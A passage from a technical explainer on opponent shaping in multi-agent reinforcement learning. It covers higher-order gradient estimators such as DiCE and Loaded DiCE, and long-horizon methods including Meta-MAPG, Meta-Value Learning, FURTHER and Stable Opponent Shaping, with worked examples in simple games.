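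so the slope is 1 − 4θ and the second derivative is −4 everywhere. Now suppose the agent builds a new surrogate loss from its gradient estimate and differentiates that. The product ∇f ∇log p averages −2, since heads and tails contribute −1 each, and the remaining terms average zero. The product belongs in the second derivative twice, which gives −4. The surrogate includes it once and gives −2.

An optimiser that uses the wrong second derivative may never converge. Newton's method divides the slope by the second derivative to find its step. From θ = 0.1, where the slope is 0.6, the correct value gives a step straight to the maximum at 0.25. The surrogate value doubles the step and lands on 0.4, where the slope is −0.6, and the next step returns to 0.1.

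If the payoff does not depend directly on θ, as with ordinary game rewards, then ∇f is zero and the rebuilt surrogate gives the correct second derivative, though its third and higher derivatives are still wrong. But many learning algorithms add an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy unpredictable. This bonus depends directly on θ, so the second derivative is wrong again.

A cruder shortcut is to differentiate the original surrogate twice without rebuilding it. Finn and colleagues did this in 2017 in MAML, a method that trains a starting policy to adapt to new tasks in a few gradient steps. In LOLA, the shortcut would remove the shaping term. Agent 2's surrogate has the gradient R̂₂S₂. The library treats R̂₂ as a constant and S₂ does not depend on θ₁, so the mixed derivative is zero in every episode, and the library gives no error message.

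### The MagicBox operator

DiCE attaches to each reward an operator called MagicBox, written □. For a set of sampled actions, let ℓ be the sum of their log probabilities. Then

□ = exp(ℓ − stopgrad(ℓ))

The function stopgrad, available in PyTorch and TensorFlow, returns the value of its input but has a slope of zero. The exponent is therefore always 0 and □ always equals 1, so multiplying a reward by □ leaves its value unchanged.

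Its slope is another matter. Only the first ℓ in the exponent contributes, and the slope of ℓ is the score S, so

∇□ = □S

The box is still there on the right-hand side, ready for the next derivative:

∇²□ = □(SSᵀ + ∇S)

Each differentiation introduces another score factor, as sampled play requires. In the coin example, the second derivative of □f includes the term ∇f ∇log p twice and averages −4. With two players, the mixed derivative of □R₂ is R₂S₁S₂ᵀ, the same expression that the 2017 LOLA paper derived by hand.

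For a whole episode, the DiCE objective is

Σₜ □(actions up to round t) γᵗrₜ

Each reward gets a box that covers only the actions that could have affected it. Foerster and colleagues prove that the derivatives of the sum of these boxed rewards are correct on average at every order. The library can also multiply the table of second derivatives by a set of weights without building the full table, by differentiating a weighted sum of first derivatives. This matters for networks, since the table for two players with 1,000 parameters each includes a million mixed derivatives.

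### LOLA-DiCE line by line

Agent 1 updates its parameters as follows.

1. It copies the opponent's parameters θ₂ into θ₂′. The lines below change only the copy.
2. It repeats lines 3 and 4 K times, once for each look-ahead step.
3. It plays a batch of episodes between its own policy and the copy.
4. It estimates the gradient of agent 2's return from that batch with the DiCE objective, and moves the copy: θ₂′ ← θ₂′ + η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂′).
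5. The loop ends.
6. It plays a fresh batch between its own policy and the updated copy.
7. It differentiates its own DiCE objective for this last batch with respect to θ₁ and takes a step of size δ.

The derivative in line 7 includes two effects of θ₁. Agent 1's parameters affect its actions in the final batch, and they also affected every update to the copy in line 4. The library keeps the second effect because it stores line 4 as a formula rather than a number, and because the boxes there cover both players' actions. If they covered only agent 2's actions, the stored update would not depend on θ₁.

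The calculation follows the exact form of LOLA, so it includes the prediction term and allows any number of look-ahead steps.

### What the experiments found

Foerster and colleagues first checked DiCE on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where a formula gives the true derivatives. With 100,000 samples, the correlation between estimated and true values was 0.999 for the gradients and 0.97 for the Hessians. Judging by the squares of these correlations, error made up about 0.2% of the variation in the estimated gradients and about 6% in the estimated Hessians. By this measure, the second-order estimates were about thirty times noisier, even with a correct estimator and that many samples.

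They then trained agents on the same game with episodes of 150 rounds, batches of only 64 episodes and a look-ahead rate of 1. LOLA-DiCE agents found cooperative strategies with high returns for both players. The original LOLA, which had needed batches of about 4,000 in 2017, did not learn stably with batches of 64. Each curve is an average of five runs.

LOLA-DiCE reduces the number of episodes by less than the batch sizes suggest, because it plays a new batch for each look-ahead step and another at the end. With one look-ahead step, each update uses two batches, or 128 episodes. If the original LOLA used a single batch of 4,000 for all its estimates, the reduction is still large, at about 31-fold instead of 62-fold.

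### What caused the gain?

At least with one look-ahead step, the original estimate of the mixed derivative was already right on average, so the improvement cannot have come from correcting a wrong derivative. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the 2017 method as a multi-agent version of the correct higher-order estimators, combined with a Taylor expansion.

One possible reason LOLA-DiCE helps is that it drops the Taylor expansion, which could differ a good deal from the exact form at a look-ahead rate of 1. It also estimates the two factors of the shaping term from separate batches, so their errors are independent. Both changes make the update more accurate on average, but neither reduces the noise in the mixed derivative.

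DiCE's baseline helps less than it first appears to, although Foerster and colleagues found it essential for accurate gradients. It subtracts a reference value only from the score of each separate action, while the mixed derivative consists of products of scores from two actions. In the coin-choosing example with 150 choices per player and a constant return of 1, the baseline removes all the noise from the first derivative but leaves the mixed second derivative with a standard deviation of 37.5. *A Baseline for Any Order Gradient Estimation in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Mao, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) confirms that DiCE's own baseline works only at first order.

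The additional look-ahead steps may have mattered more. Simulating several steps gives agent 1 more influence over the opponent, which strengthens the shaping term relative to the naive pull towards defection. Each step also uses its own batch, which averages out some of the noise, much as a larger batch would. A high look-ahead rate also strengthens the shaping term, but it amplifies the term's noise equally.

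Liu and colleagues reran LOLA-DiCE with one look-ahead step over ten random seeds. It failed with 128 episodes for the simulated opponent step but succeeded with 1,024, so the direct objective alone does not make small batches reliable. Their settings differed from those of the 2018 experiment, with a look-ahead rate of 0.3 and episodes of 100 rounds, and they started from a public code base that was not the one linked in the DiCE paper. They report that this code used one fixed seed by default and that its results changed greatly with other seeds. The 2018 experiment used five runs, which is few for a method this sensitive to the seed.

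They also separated the sources of error. They used stopgrad to build a simulated step that took its value from one estimate and its derivatives from another, then replaced each in turn with the exact quantity. Noise in the second derivative was the main problem. Correcting the value of the step, which removes compositional bias, raised returns less than correcting the derivatives did.

Reusing old episodes helped with both. Liu and colleagues kept up to 1,024 episodes and weighted each by its probability under the current policies divided by its probability under the policies that produced it. This gives the agent more data without playing extra episodes, but the weights become erratic once the policies have changed much.

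### Baselines that work at every order

Mao and colleagues added another baseline term for the higher derivatives. It reuses the agent's existing value function from the first-order baseline and leaves the first derivative unchanged. They report that the term greatly reduces variance at second order and, in experiments, also reduces it at third and fourth order.

*Storchastic* (2021), a general framework for differentiating through random choices, explains how an any-order baseline works. Each product of scores uses the baseline of its latest action, so the product for actions in rounds 3 and 10 uses the baseline for round 10. The paper also gives a counterexample to an earlier design that considered only choices that directly influence each other. When two choices depend on the same parameter but neither affects the other, that design gives the product of their scores no baseline. Simultaneous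 moves in a game are similar, since neither player's move affects the other's in the same round.

Papers disagree somewhat about how far these baselines keep estimates unbiased. Farquhar and colleagues write that Mao and colleagues and a separate group working on MAML arrived at the same solution in 2019, but that neither group proved it unbiased beyond second order. *Unifying Gradient Estimators for Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) finds that the MAML group's version biases the overall estimate. In Farquhar and colleagues' tests, Mao's version behaved like an unbiased estimator.

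*Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation* (2026) studies second derivatives estimated from random changes to the parameters instead of sampled actions. It proves that any constant baseline leaves such an estimate unbiased, and that with many parameters the constant with the least variance approaches the function's expected value. An average return is therefore a sensible default baseline for estimating second derivatives as well as first derivatives.

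### Accepting some bias

Rothfuss and colleagues (2018) took a different approach and removed most of the products of scores from the estimate. Their *low-variance curvature* estimator gives each action its own box and multiplies it by the return from that round onwards:

Σₜ □(action t) Rₜ

The estimator's first derivative is correct. Its second derivative contains only products of scores from the same round, which makes it less noisy but biased. *MAME* (2019), a later paper on adapting to new tasks, calls the bias slight and says the estimator gives stable updates.

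For shaping, the bias could be large. In the earlier worked LOLA step, both players start by cooperating half the time whatever the other did. The true mixed derivative pushes agent 1 towards tit-for-tat, because agent 1's reply in the next round changes what agent 2's move is worth. If the low-variance estimator is applied to both players' moves round by round, it drops the terms that pair agent 2's move with agent 1's later reply. The remaining same-round pairs average zero at this starting point, so the whole shaping term vanishes. Rothfuss and colleagues designed the estimator for MAML, where a single learner's curvature plays a different role.

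Farquhar and colleagues' Loaded DiCE (2019) offers a middle way. It starts by regrouping the DiCE sum so that each return stands next to the action that precedes it:

Σₜ γᵗ [□(actions up to t) − □(actions before t)] Rₜ

The bracket always equals zero, but its first derivative is the score of action t, and its second derivative adds the products of that score with the scores of earlier actions. This form lets the agent replace Rₜ with an *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action was than the average action in the same situation. The replacement removes the noise from chance events after round t. Errors in the agent's value function then bias the result, and a setting, τ, controls how heavily the estimate relies on that function instead of on sampled rewards.

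Loaded DiCE also discounts past dependencies by a factor λ, so a pair of actions d rounds apart gets the weight λᵈ. At λ = 1 every pair counts fully, and at λ = 0 only same-round pairs remain, as in the low-variance estimator. First derivatives do not depend on λ.

The coin-choosing example, again with a constant return of 1 and no baseline, shows how the discount helps. The right-hand columns give the weight on agent 1's reply to a move by agent 2.

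| λ | Standard deviation of the mixed derivative | Weight on a reply one round later | Weight on a reply five rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9.3 | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 |

If all the useful signal comes from replies one round later, λ = 0.5 halves that signal but cuts the noise more than ninefold, which helps as much as collecting about 22 times as many episodes. If retaliation takes five rounds, the same setting is worse than no discount. Tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma replies in the next round, but an agent in the Coin Game may need several moves to reach a coin and punish a theft. A suitable λ therefore depends on how quickly agents can respond to each other.

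### What tests of these estimators found

Farquhar and colleagues tested derivatives up to third order on small random decision problems with five states and four actions, where exact values are available. DiCE, DiCE with Mao's baseline and Loaded DiCE at λ = 1 all approached the true values as batches grew. Loaded DiCE converged much faster, but it used the exact value function. When the researchers added errors to that function, relying on it more heavily reduced noise and increased bias at every order. Lowering λ also reduced noise and increased bias for second and third derivatives, though not perfectly smoothly.

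They then used Loaded DiCE in MAML to train a simulated cheetah that had to adapt to new running tasks. In both tasks, λ = 1, the only setting that omits no dependencies, was too noisy. When the cheetah had to match a target speed, a low but non-zero λ noticeably sped up learning, but performance levelled off at about the same point. The tests did not include two agents learning from each other.

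Liu and colleagues compared four estimators on small random problems with one simulated learning step. Plain DiCE matched the true meta-gradient worst in every case, worse even than the naive double differentiation it was invented to replace. The other three estimators used value functions while DiCE used raw returns, so the comparison is not quite even. Still, a biased estimate was more accurate than an unbiased one at the sample sizes they tried. The ranking may not hold with more simulated steps. In a test where the agent learned an extra reward for itself, naive differentiation lost most of its accuracy after five simulated steps, while the low-variance estimator stayed fairly accurate.

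Vuorio and colleagues object to DiCE-style Hessians because real learners take sampled steps. They tested the estimators on a problem in which an agent learns which of several options gives the most reward, while a meta-gradient adjusts two learning rates, one for early training and one for late. They started from nine different pairs of rates. An estimator with the sampling correction converged to the same optimum as a brute-force calculation that changed each rate slightly and compared the results. DiCE and naive differentiation both drifted away from that optimum.

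In a harder task, an agent searched a grid for objects whose rewards switched every 6,400 steps. The correction seemed to help at short look-aheads but made learning very slow at long ones. *Evolution strategies*, which perturb the parameters at random instead of differentiating through learning, improved quickly and then lost their gains. Vuorio and colleagues concluded that every estimator they tried had severe drawbacks.

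Liu and colleagues accept that the corrected estimator is unbiased when the learner takes sampled steps, but object that its variance is too high. They add that it is still unclear what an unbiased gradient should measure for LOLA, where two agents learn once and cannot restart.

### Recent refinements

Newer work has improved some of the theory for single learners. *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization* (2025) derives the same kind of score-based Hessian for an optimiser that uses curvature to choose its steps. The usual bound on the bias from a noisy simulated step shrinks only with the square root of the number of episodes, and *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) proves a tighter one. This is plausible because, if the errors in the step average zero and the outer gradient changes smoothly, their effects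 largely cancel. The remaining bias depends on the variance of the errors, which is inversely proportional to the number of episodes.

Noise is harder to fix. The same 2026 paper splits the variance of its meta-gradient into parts due to the outer gradient, the inner gradient and the curvature, and notes that the curvature part is the only one an agent cannot reduce by reusing data it already collects.

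*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* estimates the shaping gradient once per round of data collection and adds an equal fraction of it to every step of an otherwise standard learning algorithm. This saves computation and avoids differentiating through those steps. But the steps all use the same estimate rather than an average of several, so any error in it enters the policy in full.

### The assumed opponent stays the same

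All these estimators differentiate a learning rule that agent 1 assumes in advance for the opponent, and LOLA-DiCE still requires the opponent's policy, rewards and step size. More episodes, a better baseline or a well-chosen λ bring the estimate closer to the derivative of that assumed rule, whether or not the opponent follows it. If the opponent learns at a tenth of the assumed rate, then for small steps the shaping term is about ten times too large, even if the estimator has no noise.

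## Why is one learning step too short for a long-term strategy?

Even a noiseless derivative of LOLA's objective measures only the effect of one opponent update. The objective leaves out all later updates by either agent. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) call LOLA and its relatives myopic for this reason. A myopic agent undervalues any strategy that lowers its reward at first but brings benefits that build up over many updates.

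### An incentive that pays off slowly

Suppose a shaping agent can offer its opponent an incentive of size θ, which lowers the agent's return by 0.3θ in every episode. In response, the opponent's helpfulness φ rises by ηθ at each update, with η = 0.1. Each unit of φ adds 1 to the agent's return per episode, so the agent's return in an episode is φ − 0.3θ.

After one update, an extra unit of incentive has raised φ by 0.1 but directly reduces the agent's reward by 0.3, so the gradient in θ is −0.2. LOLA computes the same gradient by adding a naive term of −0.3 and a shaping term of +0.1, so it drops the incentive. But φ keeps rising as long as the incentive stays in place. Averaged over ten updates, the extra unit raises φ by 0.55, so the gradient is 0.55 − 0.3 = +0.25 and the agent should keep the incentive.

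For K updates, the gradient of the average return is 0.1(K + 1)/2 − 0.3, which is zero at K = 5 and positive for larger K.

| Opponent updates counted | Gradient of the average return | Gradient of the return after the last update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
| 10 | +0.25 | +0.70 |
| 20 | +0.75 | +1.70 |

LOLA-DiCE uses the criterion in the right-hand column, because it measures its return only against the final version of the opponent and ignores what happens during the updates. That can make an agent give too much incentive. With four updates the end-point gradient is +0.1, yet over those four episodes a unit of incentive lowers the agent's return by 1.2 and raises it by only 1.0.

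All these figures hold θ fixed. An agent that planned its own later updates could keep θ at 1 for ten updates and then withdraw it. In this simple model, φ would stay at 1, and the agent would go on collecting 1 per episode without giving up any reward. LOLA cannot represent such a plan. *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) points out that LOLA simulates an update by the opponent alone, which amounts to assuming that the agent does not change.

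### Why one-step LOLA finds tit-for-tat anyway

One-step LOLA can learn tit-for-tat, which looks like a long-term strategy, in most runs of the iterated prisoner's dilemma because the agent recomputes the shaping term after every update. If the incentive in the example cost 0.05 instead of 0.3, the one-step gradient would be +0.05. The agent would then raise the incentive at every update, and φ would build up without any long-range planning. In this model, a longer horizon changes the decision only when the incentive costs more than the gain from a single update.

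In the prisoner's dilemma, the renewed pressure also produces a policy that keeps shaping the opponent by itself. Once agent 1's reciprocity r exceeds one half, a naive opponent follows its own gradient towards cooperation, over many updates that LOLA never simulated. Tit-for-tat also sacrifices no reward while both players cooperate, because it punishes only defection.

This defence of short horizons fails when the one-step calculation pushes the wrong way from the start. If that calculation gives −0.2, repeating it just removes the incentive faster. In the earlier worked LOLA step, agent 1's willingness to reward cooperation rose only if the look-ahead rate was above 0.25, which raises the question of whether a higher rate can replace a longer horizon.

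### Can a larger look-ahead rate replace a longer horizon?

In the incentive example, one larger assumed step can replace ten smaller ones. A single step with a look-ahead rate of 0.55 gives a gradient of 0.55 − 0.3 = +0.25, exactly the average over ten steps of 0.1 each. The two match because the opponent's response to the incentive never weakens.

Learning usually levels off, however. Suppose the opponent's return is θφ − φ²/2, so that each update moves φ by η(θ − φ) and φ settles at θ. Starting from zero, thirty updates at η = 0.1 bring φ to 0.96θ, but a single step with a look-ahead rate of 3 predicts 3θ. The agent then expects three units of help per unit of incentive, when it can never get more than one. It would give up anything worth less than three units of help to provide one unit of incentive. Simulating more steps at that rate makes the prediction worse, because φ jumps to −3θ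 and then to 9θ.

The exact form of LOLA can also err in the opposite direction. If helpfulness is a probability and the opponent's parameter is its log odds, a large step might take the log odds from 0 to 10, which reduces the slope of the probability from 0.25 to about 0.00005. An agent that evaluates its return after the step will estimate that it has almost no influence. The Taylor form uses the slope at the starting point, so its shaping term grows in proportion to the look-ahead rate without limit.

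That growth can make the agents' real updates diverge. Take a zero-sum game in which player 1 chooses a number x, player 2 chooses a number y, and player 1 receives xy from player 2. The equilibrium is zero for both. Two players that use the 2017 update with step size δ follow

x ← x + δ(y − ηx)

y ← y − δ(x + ηy)

and each round of updates multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √((1 − δη)² + δ²). With δ = 0.5, naive learners (η = 0) spiral outwards, 12% further with each update. LOLA agents converge if the look-ahead rate is between 0.27 and 3.73. At a rate of 5, they move 58% further away with each update.

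Cooijmans and colleagues tested the substitution in the Logistic Game, where each player's policy is again a single number. The game has two stable outcomes. Their payoff formula gives each player about −0.1 when both numbers are near −5 and about 3.9 when both are near 5. But a player gains by raising its number only while the other player's number is positive, so the first player to move up from the low outcome reduces its own payoff. If player 1 holds its number at 5 while player 2's is at −4, player 1 scores about −3.9, and player 2 needs about 18 naive updates with a step size of 1 to climb above zero. The first update moves player 2 by less than 0.08, and a one-step look-ahead at that rate would include only that movement.

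Cooijmans and colleagues found that naive learners went to whichever outcome was closer to their starting point, and that LOLA reached the better outcome from only slightly more starting points than they did. Raising LOLA's look-ahead rate helped little and eventually made learning unstable.

### What do more look-ahead steps buy?

Simulating K separate steps avoids the straight-line error, because the agent recalculates the opponent's gradient at every point the opponent reaches. In the example where learning levels off, thirty simulated steps of 0.1 give the correct 0.96θ.

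The number of simulated learning steps, K, stays small in practice because each step needs its own batch of episodes and multiplies the gradient by another noisy Jacobian. The software also has to store all K steps to differentiate through them.

Mistakes about the opponent's learning rule also build up with each simulated update. If the opponent in the incentive example learns at a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.1, the agent overestimates φ by 0.05θ after one update and by 0.5θ after ten. LOLA-DiCE also holds agent 1's policy fixed throughout the simulation, although agent 1 will change it after the next update, so a longer simulation is less realistic even when the model of the opponent is perfect.

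### Meta-MAPG plans a chain of updates

Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, include both players' learning in the objective. Their method, Meta-MAPG, lets agent 1 choose its starting parameters, θ₁(0). Both agents then take L naive updates, and agent 1 maximises its expected total return along the way:

E[V₁(θ₁(1), θ₂(1)) + … + V₁(θ₁(L), θ₂(L))]

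The average is over the opponents that agent 1 might meet and the episodes they play. The sum begins after the first update, so it doesn't include losses from the opening episodes.

The gradient of the objective has three parts. The first is the usual score of agent 1's actions in the opening episodes. The second, the *own-learning term*, covers the effect of θ₁(0) on agent 1's later policies. The third, the *peer-learning term*, covers its effect on the opponent's later policies. This term has the same function as LOLA's shaping term but covers the whole chain. Meta-PG, an earlier single-agent method, has only the first two parts.

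The game with payoff xy shows what that omission can cost. Suppose the opponent starts at y = 1 and both players take one naive step of size 0.1. If agent 1 starts at x, its return after the step is

(x + 0.1)(1 − 0.1x)

which peaks at about 2.55 when x = 4.95. An agent without the peer-learning term treats the second bracket as fixed and keeps raising x as long as that bracket is positive. It stops at x = 10, where the opponent's update takes y to zero and agent 1's return is zero. When Kim and colleagues ran such a game with randomly drawn opponents, Meta-PG's results got worse during training, while Meta-MAPG converged to a winning strategy.

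They also trained agents for the iterated prisoner's dilemma against a population of learners, some of which started out mostly cooperating and others mostly defecting. An agent's score is its reward summed over the policies that follow the first update. Against new opponents from that population, Meta-MAPG scored 13.77 and Meta-PG scored 6.13. Against opponents unlike those in training, the scores were 11.12 and 7.60. The Meta-MAPG agent cooperated at first, then took advantage of its opponent as the opponent learned to cooperate, much like the plan of offering an incentive and later withdrawing it. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent lost slightly in the first two batches of episodes and won much more in the later ones.

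The method needs the opponents' parameters during training. Kim and colleagues tried replacing them with a model fitted to the opponents' observed actions. This lowered the score, but the method still beat Meta-PG. After training, the agent needs only its own observations and rewards.

Meta-MAPG's horizon is longer than LOLA's but still short. Lu and colleagues report that it scales to only 7 updates in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 100 in their own experiments. To make a comparison possible, they built a variant called M-MAML that uses exact derivatives.

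Cooijmans and colleagues later trained their own version of M-MAML over 300 updates and tested it against a naive learner. It averaged −1.40 per round, slightly worse than one-step LOLA's −1.36. A long horizon evidently does little for an agent that chooses only its starting point. After that, M-MAML follows the naive gradient, which pulls it towards defection, whereas LOLA tries to shape its opponent at every update.

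Looking ahead at the opponent's learning also helps less when the players want the same thing. Kim and colleagues tested a simulated running robot in which separate agents controlled the front and back legs and shared a reward. Meta-MAPG and Meta-PG performed about equally well, presumably because the partner was already learning to do what helped both.

### Meta-Value Learning estimates the value of future learning

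Cooijmans and colleagues designed Meta-Value Learning, or MeVa, to combine a long horizon with a new decision at every update. It assigns a *meta-value* to each pair of policies, which is agent 1's return now plus its discounted returns after all later updates:

W₁(θ₁, θ₂) = V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + g W₁(θ₁′, θ₂′)

Here θ₁′ and θ₂′ are the parameters after both players' next updates, and g is a discount per update, separate from the discount γ per round. The agent then climbs the meta-value instead of its current return:

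θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁W₁(θ₁, θ₂)

In the incentive example with a fixed θ, scaling the weights to sum to 1 gives a gradient of 0.1g/(1 − g) − 0.3. This gradient is negative at g = 0.5, zero at g = 0.75 and +0.6 at g = 0.9.

The definition is circular, since the updates that determine W₁ themselves depend on W₁. MeVa handles this by training a neural network to predict the meta-value:

1. The agent starts from a random pair of policies. It updates its own policy with the gradient of the network's current prediction and observes the opponent's new parameters.
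2. It repeats this for a run of updates and records the return at each one.
3. It adjusts the network so that each prediction moves closer to the return at that point plus g times the prediction for the next pair of policies.
4. It starts again from new policies.

The network learns from actual updates, so the agent needs no formula for the opponent's learning rule. The agent uses the trained network's gradient with respect to θ₁ instead of differentiating through a chain of updates, and the horizon depends on g rather than on how many steps the software can unroll.

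In the Logistic Game, MeVa reached the better outcome from every starting point surveyed when g was above 0.9. Both players used MeVa, so neither had to wait for a naive partner. The prisoner's dilemma results show the benefit of the longer horizon more clearly. The table gives the average reward per round against a naive learner, with g = 0.95 for MeVa.

| Shaping agent | Its own reward | The naive learner's reward |
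|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.36 | −1.38 |
| M-MAML | −1.40 | −1.52 |
| MeVa | −0.55 | −2.00 |

LOLA's assumption about its opponent is correct in this match, and MeVa, like LOLA, changes its policy by gradient steps. The difference between their results is therefore good evidence that the short horizon limits LOLA's performance. Lu and colleagues suspected the same cause when their long-horizon method earned −0.51 against a naive learner and LOLA earned −1.30. However, their agent can also replace its whole policy at every update, which is a separate advantage.

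MeVa gained mostly by taking reward from its opponent. Against a naive learner, it received 0.81 more per round than LOLA did, while the learner received 0.62 less than it did against LOLA. MeVa began with an *extortion* policy, which makes cooperation the opponent's best reply but keeps most of the benefit for the extorting player. It then seemed to exploit the naive learner's adjustments as they happened. Two MeVa agents averaged −1.05 against each other, no better than the −1.04 of two LOLA agents. In this game, looking further ahead made an agent much better at exploiting a naive learner but did not improve cooperation between shapers.

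A high discount factor, g, wasn't enough to produce these results. When Cooijmans and colleagues trained the network only for g = 0.95, the agents ended in mutual defection. Training it on many values of g at once worked, possibly because the network then had to distinguish policies that look alike at a single value of g. Another variant, in which each prediction was corrected using only the next one, seemed to learn only the short-term effects of an update.

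MeVa's main limitation is that its network must take both players' complete policies as input, which is easy when each policy is five numbers and very hard when the policies are neural networks. The agent must also be able to see the opponent's parameters. The experiments used exact returns, so they don't show how well the method works with sampled play. The horizon is also harder to set than it looks, because g counts updates, and how much an update changes a policy depends on the learning rate and on how the parameters represent the policy.

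### FURTHER optimises where learning ends up

With any discount factor below 1, sufficiently distant rewards count for almost nothing. Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, remove discounting altogether. Their method, FURTHER, maximises the average reward per round as the number of rounds T grows without limit:

lim E[(r₁(1) + … + r₁(T)) / T]

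where r₁(t) is agent 1's reward in round t and the opponents keep learning throughout. A temporary loss has no effect on this average, while a permanent cost counts in full. In the example where φ levels off at θ, each unit of a permanent incentive is worth 1 − 0.3 = +0.7 per episode, however slowly the opponent learns.

FURTHER requires less access to the opponent than Meta-MAPG or MeVa because it observes the other agents' actions and infers their strategies. One neural network keeps a running summary of each opponent's strategy and predicts how that strategy will change after the latest round. A second network checks the summary by using it to predict the opponent's actions. The agent's policy takes the summary as an input, so the agent can respond as the opponent's strategy changes.

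To train the policy, FURTHER estimates how far rewards from the current situation onwards will exceed or fall short of the long-run average. This gives the agent a reason to reach a good outcome quickly, which the long-run average alone does not.

Kim and colleagues tested FURTHER on a repeated coordination game called Bach or Stravinsky. The players score only when they choose the same option, but Bach is worth more to the FURTHER agent and Stravinsky is worth more to its opponent. The opponent was a *Q-learner*, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, and its initial estimates favoured Stravinsky. The FURTHER agent kept choosing Bach and scored nothing until the opponent's estimate for Stravinsky fell far enough that the opponent switched. From then on, the agent received 2 points per round. It reached this outcome consistently over 20 training runs.

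A competing method called LILI, which also infers the opponent's changing strategy but maximises discounted reward, often ended up at Stravinsky, the worse outcome for agent 1. Discounting discourages waiting for a better outcome. If coordinating on Stravinsky gives agent 1 one point per round, as in the usual version of the game, then waiting n rounds to get 2 points per round instead is worthwhile only if 2γⁿ is greater than 1. For a wait of 10 rounds, γ must be above 0.933, and for 100 rounds it must be above 0.993. In principle LILI could use a γ that high, but its learning became unstable as γ approached 1, and it fell short of the best outcome at every value Kim and colleagues tried.

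The advantage was smaller in a more complex game, in which two simulated four-legged robots try to push each other out of a ring. FURTHER won 60.6% of its matches against LILI and 63.9% against MASAC, a method that ignores the opponent's learning.

FURTHER's infinite horizon can also be a weakness. In the limit, waiting ten thousand rounds for a reward is no worse than waiting ten, so the objective can favour a sacrifice that brings no benefit if the interaction ends early. The analysis also assumes that everyone's learning is random enough for the starting policies to eventually stop mattering. A real opponent that explores less and less may settle on a policy before the agent can influence that choice.

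The practical version of FURTHER also leaves out the agent's own learning. The general theory lets an agent choose its update rule as well as its policy, but Kim and colleagues considered that search too computationally demanding over long horizons. They instead train one fixed policy, which can react to the opponent's inferred strategy but, unlike MeVa, does not plan its own future updates.

Lee and colleagues' 2026 method uses a long but finite horizon. It trains an update rule to maximise the agent's average return over the first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates, with the four averages weighted equally. The shorter periods reward fast adaptation, and the longer ones penalise a rule whose early gains do not last.

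## What happens when both players shape each other?

When two LOLA agents learn together, neither takes the naive step that the other expects, so each bases its update on a false prediction. This error did no visible harm in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where pairs of LOLA agents mostly cooperated. In other games, it leaves both players worse off than two naive learners.

### The Tandem game

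Letcher and colleagues designed a small game that shows the harm. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y. The bicycle moves smoothly only if the forces roughly cancel, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses, which are returns with the sign reversed, are

L₁ = (x + y)² − 2x

L₂ = (x + y)² − 2y

The derivative of each rider's loss with respect to their own force is 2(x + y) − 2, so naive learners stop when x + y = 1. Every point on this line is a *stable fixed point*, meaning that both derivatives are zero there and naive learning returns to the line after a small disturbance. Riders who start with equal force stop at x = y = 0.5, where each has a loss of 0. Both would do better at x = y = 0.25, where each has a loss of −0.25, but from there either rider could lower their own loss by pedalling harder.

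Now let both riders use the exact form of LOLA with a look-ahead rate η of 0.1. Rider 1 expects rider 2's force to change by −0.2(x + y − 1). An extra unit of x should therefore make rider 2 ease off by 0.2, so that the total rises by only 0.8. Pedalling harder looks cheaper than it is. Rider 1's slope becomes

2 × 0.8 × (0.8(x + y) + 0.2) − 2

which is zero at x + y = 1.3125. Rider 2 makes the same calculation, and equal riders end up with losses of about 0.41 each. At that point each rider still expects the other to ease off by 0.0625 at the next update. Neither does, and LOLA has no way of learning from the failed prediction.

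The Taylor form with all three terms overshoots slightly more, stopping at 1.333 with losses of 4/9. The update published in 2017, which drops the prediction term, stops at 1.25 with losses of about 0.31.

*Stability and Exploitation in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, 2018) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and attributes it to two errors. Each agent wrongly assumes that its opponent is naive and that the opponent can respond within the same update. Much of the later research is about whether correcting the first error is enough.

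Moving away from a fixed point can leave both players better off. Letcher gives the example L₁ = xy − y and L₂ = −xy + x, whose only equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both losses are zero. At a look-ahead rate of 0.1, two LOLA agents settle instead at losses of about −0.12 and −0.07. The thesis also proves that LOLA converges locally to stable fixed points in two-player zero-sum games and in games where all players share the same loss. The Tandem game belongs to neither class, because the riders' losses share one part and differ in the rest.

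### SOS reduces shaping near a fixed point

Letcher and colleagues' remedy is Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which starts from LookAhead, an older method that predicts the opponent's step without trying to shape it. In the Tandem game, LookAhead's gradient for each player is 2(1 − 2η)(x + y − 1). This is zero on the line x + y = 1, so LookAhead preserves the game's fixed points.

To keep LOLA's ability to reach cooperation, SOS adds back a fraction p of the shaping term:

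SOS gradient = LookAhead gradient + p × shaping term

With p = 1 this is the Taylor form of LOLA, and with p = 0 it is LookAhead. A constant p above zero would still move the agents off their fixed points, so SOS recalculates p at every update and takes the smaller of two limits:

1. If the shaping term opposes the LookAhead gradient, p must be small enough that shaping cancels at most a fraction a of that gradient. Otherwise this limit is 1.
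2. If the players' combined naive gradient has a length below a threshold b, the limit is the square of that length. Otherwise it is 1.

Suppose the riders start at LOLA's resting point, x + y = 1.333, with η = 0.1 and a = b = 0.5. For each rider, the LookAhead gradient is 0.533 and the shaping term is −0.533, so they cancel and LOLA stops there. Limit 1 sets p to 0.5, which leaves a gradient of 0.267. One update reduces x + y to 1.28, and further updates move it towards 1. Close to the line, limit 2 is the stricter one, and at x + y = 1.1 it caps p at 0.08.

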